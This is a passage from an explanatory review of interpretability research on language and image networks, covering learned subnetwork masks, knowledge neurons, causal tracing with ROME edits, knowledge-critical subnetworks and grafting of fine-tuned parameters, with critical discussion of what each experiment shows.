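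Inverting a mask does not always remove the function. In another check, the researchers inverted the masks in the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers whole. The network still got about 90% right on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They concluded that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the sum. The mask had isolated one of them, much as a search in the first section's two-head example would find one head or the other.

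The experiments with transformers used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into actions ("jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP"). Some versions of SCAN leave certain combinations out of the training set, such as one that includes "jump" alone but never "jump twice". Networks trained on such a set usually fail on the missing combinations, though the reason might only be that they have seen too little evidence of how "jump" behaves. To rule that out, Csordás and colleagues first trained a small transformer and an LSTM on all kinds of combinations, then froze the weights and trained masks on the restricted sets. If the frozen network handled "twice" by one general rule, the mask would have to keep the weights for that rule, and "jump twice" should still work. But both networks did much worse on the held-back commands after masking. In the LSTM, the mask trained without combinations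 of "jump" had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "JUMP". Transformers trained on school mathematics also lost accuracy on hard problems when the masks were trained on easy ones that followed the same rules.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. Another possible explanation is that the networks contained both a general rule and a set of special cases that needed fewer weights, in which case the sparsity penalty would favour the special cases. The result shows that weights sufficient for the restricted set are not sufficient for the rest, but it is weaker evidence that the networks contain no general rule.

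### Subnetwork probing

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. A high score is ambiguous, because the probe may have learned the task on its own. A very simple probe avoids this but can miss properties that the model stores in a more complicated form. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed removing parameters instead of adding them. Their method, subnetwork probing, freezes the model and uses the hard concrete distribution to search for a subnetwork that performs the task. Conmy and colleagues later adapted it to find circuits.

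They applied it to BERT on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (working out which word depends on which, and how) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on). The method still adds a small output layer for each task and trains it along with the mask. They compared it with an ordinary probe that had one hidden layer and the same kind of output layer. By default, each mask value covered one neuron, here meaning a single column of a weight matrix. The sparsity penalty stayed at zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed constant.

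As controls, Cao and colleagues probed two randomized versions of BERT. In one they reset the layers to random values but kept the trained word embeddings, and in the other they reset everything. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the randomized ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights of each model.

| Task | Model | Subnetwork probe | Ordinary probe | Fine-tuning |
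|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Trained BERT | 93.4 | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Layers reset | 87.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Everything reset | 71.5 | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing | Trained BERT | 86.9 | 76.7 | 89.9 |
| Dependency parsing | Layers reset | 54.3 | 54.1 | 79.1 |
| Dependency parsing | Everything reset | 39.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| Named entity recognition | Trained BERT | 87.9 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
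| Named entity recognition | Layers reset | 68.1 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
| Named entity recognition | Everything reset | 30.8 | 53.3 | 70.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the ordinary one on trained models and less accurate on random models. On trained models, it was more accurate on all three tasks, by 3 to 10 points. But it was also more accurate at part-of-speech tagging on both random models, which contradicts the abstract. On parsing and entity recognition, the two probes were within about a point of each other when only the layers were reset. The subnetwork probe was clearly less accurate on these two tasks only in the fully reset model, by 22 points for entity recognition but just 3 for parsing.

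The gap between the trained and the random model may be a better measure, since it shows how much of a score depends on what the model has learned. By that measure, the subnetwork probe did better in all six comparisons. For parsing, full reset lowered its score by 47 points and the ordinary probe's by 34. For part-of-speech tagging, the advantage was under a point (21.9 against 21.1).

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes at equal complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down a probe's parameters. Each mask entry takes one bit. The ordinary probe's parameters are real numbers, which they counted as anything from 1 to 32 bits each. They simplified the mask by letting each entry control a larger block of weights, and the ordinary probe by restricting the rank of its hidden layer. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when the ordinary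 probe's parameters were counted at one bit each. For tagging and parsing, it stayed accurate with only 72 bits, one for each large weight matrix in BERT, while the ordinary probe had already become much less accurate at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits exclude the output layer, so these tasks took a little more new information than that.

A mask also shows where the kept weights are. To locate them, Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while keeping the score within 10% of the fine-tuned model's, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. The weights for part-of-speech tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing came next, and those for entity recognition were highest. Earlier work had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer. In the random model, the kept weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the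 order seems to come from BERT's training and not from the search.

### Can a mask create the function it finds?

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a mask with high accuracy may not reveal something that was already in the network. Suppose an input reaches an output through four parallel links with the weights 0.3, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.2. The weights add up to 0, so the input has no effect on the output. If a mask keeps only the first and third links, their weights add up to 1 and the output equals the input, even though both weights still have their original values.

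The same thing happens in real networks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) trained masks over a fixed image classifier to teach it new tasks. On a variety of classification tasks, some very different from the original one, the masked network did about as well as networks fine-tuned for the task. Each new task required only one extra bit per weight. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) trained masks over networks with random, untrained weights. Some of these subnetworks also performed well, though in Zhou and colleagues' experiments performance was best on a simple digit-recognition task and declined as tasks got harder.

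Cao and colleagues used random models to measure how accurate a mask and an output layer can be without pretrained layers, and the result depended on the task. For part-of-speech tagging, masking reached 71.5% with everything random and 87.5% with trained embeddings, so most of the 93.4% reached on trained BERT is weak evidence about its layers. (Many words have the same part of speech wherever they appear, which makes the embeddings alone quite informative.) For parsing, masking reached only 39.8% on the fully random model, against 86.9% on the trained one. Fine-tuning the same random model reached 74.5%, so masking creates new abilities much less easily than ordinary training does.

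However, these controls only partly address the objection. A trained network contains many more useful features than a random one, and a mask might recombine them into a function that the model never performs, as the masks in "Piggyback" were designed to do. Tests on random networks therefore tend to underestimate how much a mask could create in a trained one. A stricter control would use a trained model known to lack the function, but it is hard to be sure that a model lacks it.

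As another check, Csordás and colleagues applied a trained mask to half of a network's layers and left the other half unmasked. If masking had changed how the network computes, the two halves should no longer work together, but accuracy fell only a little in almost every network they tried, including the SCAN transformer. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, though a smaller version behaved like the rest. They also trained their masks only on parts of the task that the network already performed, which makes a mask less likely to create a computation that the network didn't have.

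### Looking for the parts of a compound rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to look for steps within a task. A network received four images and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three images showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results, or by matching each image to a stored template of the whole pattern. The training examples required only the combined rule.

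Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and used continuous sparsification to find a subnetwork for "inside" alone. They tested the subnetwork and the rest of the network on two sets of examples. In the first set, the odd image failed only the "inside" condition, and in the second, it failed only the "touching" condition. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the first set and the rest of the network should do better on the second. If the network uses a template, neither should do better on one set than on the other.

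They tested two convolutional image networks and BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. They also tried an image transformer, but it didn't reach 90% on any of the tasks, so all the evidence about transformers comes from BERT-Small. BERT-Small's tasks tested grammar. In one, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the odd one out had a mismatch, so the two steps were to find the subject's number and the verb's number. In the other, a pronoun such as "himself" had to match the noun it referred to.

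The subnetworks did better on their own condition in every combination of model and task. The removal tests clearly supported separate parts in some cases, but in others one condition had its own compact subnetwork while the other seemed to be spread over the network. The removal results became more consistent when BERT-Small started from pre-trained weights, but pre-training made no clear difference to the image networks.

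Lepori and colleagues repeated their experiments on random networks. Masks over a random network also produced subnetworks that performed one condition and not the other, so the first test can't establish that a trained network has separate parts. On the removal test, trained networks differed significantly from random ones in seven of the ten comparisons, including all four with BERT-Small. Removing the subnetwork from a random image network brought both conditions down to chance, and removing it from a random BERT-Small often left the model better at the condition it should have lost.

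The researchers' choice of settings makes these results look somewhat better than they should. For each network and condition, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting mask value and first masked layer. Among those whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy, they picked the combination whose removal result was most modular on validation data. They applied the settings chosen for the trained networks to the random ones, without a separate search. The study therefore shows that modular subnetworks can be found in these networks, but gives less evidence about how often an ordinary search would find them.

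The masks also varied in size and in how well they agreed across runs. In BERT-Small, the fraction they kept ranged from 0.2% to 40%. In one image network, three runs for "inside" produced nearly identical masks, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while three runs for the number of shapes agreed much less (0.13 to 0.52). The same researchers later developed circuit probing, which trains the mask on an intermediate variable instead of an answer and keeps the removal test.

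### Combining masks

If a network has reusable parts, masks for related tasks should overlap, and it might be possible to combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder transformer they had trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" returns the whole string twice and "reverse" puts its symbols in the opposite order.

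Mondorf and colleagues also used continuous sparsification, but they masked neuron activations instead of weights, using mean ablation for the neurons they dropped. They trained each mask to reproduce the full model's output rather than the correct answer, so training did not reward a mask for improving on the model. The two goals were nearly the same on the six operations that take a single string, because the model got over 95% of those answers right. To check the method, they built transformers whose weights implement four of the operations in a known way. The method recovered every neuron that each operation used.

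The circuits for the single-string operations closely reproduced the full model's behaviour, with faithfulness above 0.94 (1 is perfect). The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" (which exchanges the first and last symbols) could also perform "copy". The "copy" circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, but it could not perform their operations. Its faithfulness on "swap" was 0.64 over the whole output, but 0.01 on the symbols where swapping and copying give different results. The 0.64 therefore came almost entirely from symbols that "swap" leaves in place.

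Overlap between circuits predicted shared function poorly. Most pairs had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they were worse than other circuits at performing one another's tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo" alone, but the merged circuit got 78% of cases right. Merging "swap" and "reverse" gave 33% accuracy on "shift". But adding the "swap" circuit to the "reverse" circuit cut accuracy on "reverse" from 96% to 45%. The gains fit the idea that circuits are reusable parts, but a merged circuit also keeps more of the model than either original circuit, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

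### Masks trained on what the model gets wrong

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used subnetwork probing on a task that the whole model often failed. They trained small encoder-decoder transformers from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects ("gave the pen on the table to Liam"). In the test sentences, they described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("the friend in the room broke a cup").

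| Output | Phrase describes | Whole model correct (%) | Subnetwork correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Japanese | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formula | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Logical formula | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on half of the test sentences and scored them on the other half, so they trained the masks on thousands of examples of exactly the construction that the model had not learned. Without a random-model control, we can't tell from the table whether the mask uncovered an ability that the rest of the network had been suppressing or created a new one. Csordás and colleagues had done the reverse on SCAN, training masks on the restricted set, and generalisation got worse. In both studies, the data used to train the mask strongly influenced how well the subnetwork generalised.

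Kumon and Yanaka tested how the subnetworks worked by erasing particular grammatical information from the activations, so that no linear classifier could read it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the performance of the indirect-object subnetworks to near zero. Erasing it only for phrases that describe indirect objects reduced performance much less, although a solution based on grammar should need exactly that information. They concluded that the subnetworks relied partly on a non-compositional shortcut.

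They also trained masks on copies of the model saved at different points in training. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy on indirect objects kept rising through all 500 epochs, while the whole model's improved only slightly. The subnetwork must therefore have used something the model was still learning, even if the whole model made little use of it.

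## Finding the parameters behind a fact (2021–2026)

A single fact is narrower than a skill such as addition or part-of-speech tagging. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and say that a model knows it if the model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". From 2021, they searched neurons, layers and single weights for the parameters behind such facts. Many tested a location by editing it, because if a fact is stored there, the edit should alter that fact and little else.

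### Knowledge neurons

Much of this work rests on Geva and colleagues' proposal that an MLP block acts as a key-value memory. A neuron's weights in the first matrix form a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and its column in the second matrix is the value the block returns.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this idea to look for facts in BERT. They gave the model prompts with the object left blank and scored each MLP neuron at the blank by integrated gradients, which Hao and colleagues also used for attention links. The score adds up the slope of the correct answer's probability as one neuron rises from zero to its normal value, so it equals the drop in that probability when only that neuron is set to zero.

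A neuron can also score high because it responds to the grammar or wording of a prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons that scored high on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact, a number that partly reflects their own choice, because they adjusted the filter until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

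Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Suppressing the neurons with the highest activations instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The neurons found by attribution therefore affect the answer, but about 70% of its probability remained without them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from the value column of each knowledge neuron and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons.

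In a further test, they tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the value columns of 20 neurons. They measured the effect in perplexity, which is 100 if the model assigns the correct words a geometric mean probability of 1 in 100. For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while on other relations it rose by 1.1%. But BERT could barely predict these birthplaces to begin with. For citizenship, which it predicted much better, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

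*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) concludes that the thesis that such neurons store knowledge is at best an oversimplification, partly because the same editing methods can also change a model's grammatical behaviour. Geva and colleagues had found keys that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a", so responding to a pattern is not enough to show that a neuron holds knowledge. The BERT experiments don't show this either, since every prompt asked for the object of the fact. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" after any text about Ireland's capital would pass all these tests, even if it had no effect when the model had to predict which country has Dublin as its capital.

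Some facts also survive because neurons can stand in for one another. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 does not significantly change the answer's probability, and neither does suppressing 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five removes much of it. This is the OR gate from the first section, though each group may serve facts that the other does not. Chen and colleagues call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job.

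The search covered only pairs of neurons, because testing every subset would take too long. It first kept the neurons whose individual removal did little, then removed these two at a time. It found degenerate pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT and also in monolingual ones, so the pairs aren't simply separate copies of a fact for separate languages. The search may have missed the clearest cases, because it started from neurons with high attribution scores, and a neuron with a perfect substitute would score zero.

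Another possible reason for the weak effects is that neurons are the wrong unit. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared knowledge neurons in two Gemma-2 models with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is a feature, and a feature can draw on many neurons. Removing the most active features cut the answer's probability by about 85%, around 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Removing one feature had about three times the effect of removing one neuron.

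The features with the largest effect came from the residual stream after the MLP block, which also contains the output of every earlier layer, so their larger effect is expected. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison with neurons, and their effect was only about a tenth smaller. However, to remove a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the autoencoder's approximation, which may itself do some damage. Features are also directions in the activations, so they can show what the model represents while it recalls a fact, but they don't directly identify the weights that store it.

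### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for layers and token positions instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stores all activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
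3. The restoration run uses the same noise but resets the state at one layer and token position to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that state is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. It measures how much that one clean state recovers the answer when the subject is otherwise obscured.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected just before the model answers, but the effect in the middle layers was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

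In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they must act through later MLP blocks. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not remove the effect. They proposed that middle MLP blocks take the subject's name as input and add stored information about the subject to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

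To test the proposal, they edited a single MLP block with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the block's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new fact. The key is the vector of neuron values at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. The value comes from a search by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty if the model changes its prediction for "Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search. Only then does ROME change the matrix:

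$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ describes which keys are common and how strong they are, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the fraction cancels. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, the output for the key $(0, 1)$ stays the same, while the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts 60% as much as the output for $k_*$. Using $C^{-1}$ keeps the changes to the outputs for common keys as small as possible.

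On a standard editing test with 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so a high score on this test alone is weak evidence of where a fact was stored. The stronger evidence for ROME comes from CounterFact, a harder set of false statements. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits still held when the prompts were reworded and left facts about other subjects unchanged, while earlier methods achieved only one of the two.

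### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The researchers used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible improvement each edit achieved:

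$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 thus scores 0.5. They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovered. In practice, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers together.

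At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues tested other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and three more editing methods. They also changed the editing task, using each method to erase the true fact, strengthen it, restore the answer from the noised run, or produce the true answer from a noised subject. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most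 clearly related to editing success when they fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise, the task most like tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work in so many layers because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others have added. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, citing evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes it harder to explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

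Tracing can still be correct despite this result, because it measures which activations carry information about the answer in a particular run, and a new weight might have the most influence elsewhere. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as important, and ROME works better there on average. But their finding weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms the location tracing gave, because an edit can also work where tracing finds nothing.

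The location of an edit matters more when the test is more demanding. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested whether edited models could use a new fact in a chain of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of that person's country. After ROME edited GPT-2 Large, the model answered 53.0% of direct questions correctly but only 15.0% of chained questions.

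Their method, MCircKE, first finds a circuit for the chained question by applying integrated gradients to edges. It then trains small additions to the weight matrices in that circuit, using only the direct statement of the new fact, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This raised accuracy on chained questions to 50.4%. On a subset of 1,000 cases, the researchers compared different places to train:

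| Part of GPT-2 Large trained | Direct questions correct (%) | Chained questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| The full model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLP blocks | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random edges, same number as the circuit | 26.4 | 15.1 |

Location clearly mattered here, and changing the MLP blocks alone was not enough. But the circuit search had an advantage over ROME because it used the chained prompt, which contained information about how the model would need to use the fact. Zhao and colleagues also found that circuits for different questions overlapped much more than random ones, but they didn't compare this with training on another question's circuit. The benefit might therefore come from training a pathway that chained questions share. That would fit Hase and colleagues' results, in which the choice of layer mattered a great deal but the location of the individual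 fact hardly mattered.

### Removing a fact weight by weight

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) used learned masks to search for a small set of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts without affecting anything else. They trained each mask on the model that remains after removal, whereas subnetwork probing trains on the part the mask keeps, so they were searching for weights that are necessary for the facts rather than sufficient.

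The target facts came in small connected groups. Seven groups of 11 to 19 facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and consisted of statements such as "A message is a type of communication". Three groups of 36 to 40 came from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. The researchers froze GPT-2 small and learned a Gumbel-sigmoid mask $m$ over the weight matrices in the upper half of its layers. With $w$ for the weights, the remaining model is $f(x;(1-m)\odot w)$. The training loss has four terms:

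- The suppression term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, f(x;(1-m)\odot w)\big)$, applies to the target facts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $U$ gives every token the same probability, so this term pushes the remaining model towards having no preferred answer.
- The first maintenance term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x;w) \,\|\, f(x;(1-m)\odot w)\big)$, applies to thousands of control facts and keeps the remaining model's predictions close to the original's.
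- The second maintenance term has the same formula but applies to ordinary Wikipedia text.
- The size term is the usual penalty on large masks, here the average probability $\sigma(l_i)$ that a weight belongs to the subnetwork.

Each term mattered. Without the suppression term, the model became slightly better at the target facts. Without the control-fact term, perplexity on the target facts rose by more than 21,000, but perplexity on the control facts also rose by about 1,700, because the mask damaged the model's handling of facts in general.

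The table below gives the results for the WordNet groups with all four terms. The first row is the original model's perplexity, and the other rows are the changes in perplexity after removal.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
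| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were far more selective than random removal. The effect carried over to 20 other wordings in the three groups tested, and to larger GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Neuron masks suppressed the facts a little more strongly but damaged the control facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that superposition is the reason.

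The average rise of 591 overstates the effect, because large values dominate an average of perplexities. The rise ranged from 62 for one group to 2,217 for another. On a logarithmic scale, the probability of the correct word fell to about a third of its original value. Even the original model did not predict these facts very well, ranking the correct word about 45th on average.

The researchers also tested whether a model could relearn what it had lost. They took 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, and removed a subnetwork for the ConceptNet facts behind them. They then trained the remaining model on the test's training questions. When they trained only a new answer layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than for the full model with the same training. Removing random weights instead lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The drop from removing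 the subnetwork was only 4.0 points when they trained small additions to the weight matrices and 3.6 points when they trained the whole model, so training recovered much of what the model had lost.

To check that the loss was specific, they split the questions in half and learned a mask for each half. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points more on the half used to learn the mask than on the other half. This is modest evidence, because removing random weights lowered accuracy by up to 8 points on one of the halves.

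### Different masks for the same facts

Bayazit and colleagues ran the search with three random seeds for each of three WordNet groups. Masks for the same facts had an intersection over union of only about 3.7%, whereas repeated searches should find roughly the same mask if a group of facts had one location in the weights. Masks for different facts with the same seed overlapped almost as much, at 3.6%. Both figures are higher than expected for randomly chosen weights, and the masks tended to concentrate in the same layers and attention heads, but the weights they shared seem to have little to do with the particular facts.

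The researchers then combined the three masks for each group and measured the rise in perplexity:

| Weights removed | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Those in any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| Those in at least two | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Those in all three | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

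(The paper prints the same numbers for a different experiment, which combined masks for different facts, so one of the two sets may be a misprint.)

Removing only the weights the masks had in common barely affected the facts. Removing all three masks together raised perplexity on the facts about five times as much as removing one, though it also harmed the control facts. On a logarithmic scale, the combined effect was a little over twice that of a single mask, which is roughly what one would expect if each mask removed a partly separate contribution to the same answers.

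Removing any one of the three masks alone suppressed the facts, so the model does not appear to hold three separate copies of each fact. With separate copies, as in an OR gate, removing one would have no effect while the others remained. The result looks more like an ADDER gate, where many weights contribute and losing any large enough group lowers the output.

The masks may not mark where the facts are stored. Training a mask can create a function by choosing which weights to keep, so it might also create a failure by removing weights that used to balance others. The masks never removed all of a neuron's input or output weights, so they did not work by switching off particular neurons. Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks to express the facts instead of suppressing them. Removing the resulting subnetworks harmed the control facts too, so weights that are sufficient to produce a fact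 aren't necessarily specific to it.

A mask of this kind is therefore one of many sets of weights whose removal suppresses a fact, and three seeds are too few to estimate how many there are. Neuron masks overlapped much more between seeds (IoU 34–44%), but they were also the masks that damaged other facts. Deleting a fact from a model is difficult in practice because removing the weights in one mask leaves many others that still contribute to the answer.

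## Finding the parameters behind a fine-tuned skill (2023–2026)

Facts from pretraining are hard to locate partly because nobody has a copy of the model without them. With fine-tuning, researchers can compare the network before and after the extra training, subtracting one set of parameters from the other to see which changed. Usually most parameters have changed a little, and the hard part is finding which changes the new skill depends on.

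### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this problem skill localisation. Their method, grafting, uses a mask $\gamma$ with one entry per parameter. Parameters marked with a one take their fine-tuned values, and all others return to their pretrained values:

$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

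The second form makes it plain that a graft is the pretrained model plus a selection of the changes. The aim is to find the mask with at most $s$ ones that gives the lowest loss on the task. To search by gradient descent, Panigrahi and colleagues start from a base mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$, which typically marks the parameters that moved furthest, and learn a score $S_i$ for each parameter:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}}\odot(1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S)$$

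Here $\sigma(S_i)$ is how far training flips entry $i$ of the base mask. It starts near zero, and the search runs for only 100 steps, so the mask stays small without a sparsity penalty.

Suppose a model has four parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} = (0.5,\ -0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.3), \qquad \theta_{\text{ft}} = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ -0.6)$$

The fourth parameter moved furthest, so a base mask that selects one parameter is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. If the model needs the second parameter's new value for the task but performs better with the fourth's old one, training raises $\sigma(S_2)$ and $\sigma(S_4)$, say to 0.9 each. The mask becomes $(0, 0.9, 0, 0.1)$, which rounds to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the grafted model is $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3)$. Training can't add the first parameter to the mask, because its old and new values are equal, so its mask entry doesn't affect the loss. Setting the parameters outside the mask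 to zero, rather than to their old values, would give $(0, 0.4, 0, 0)$.

### What a small graft recovers

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 classification tasks, then looked for grafts of at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500). With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafts recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on all 12 tasks tested. With 64 examples per class, 10 of the 13 grafts passed 95% and the other 3 reached 93–94%.

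These percentages make the method look slightly better than it is, since the pretrained model could already do some of the tasks. The paper also tested grafts of the same size at random positions, which change almost nothing, and at the positions with the highest Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sensitive the pretrained model's predictions are to a parameter.

| Task (accuracy in %, F1 for QQP) | Random graft | Highest Fisher information | Learned graft | Full fine-tuning |
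|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| AG News | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| QQP | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 |

With the random graft as a stand-in for the pretrained model, the learned grafts recovered all of the gain from fine-tuning on SST-2 and 88–94% of it on the other three tasks, even though they contained only one in ten thousand parameters. Grafts of the same size made from the parameters that changed most during fine-tuning, without any search, worked much less well.

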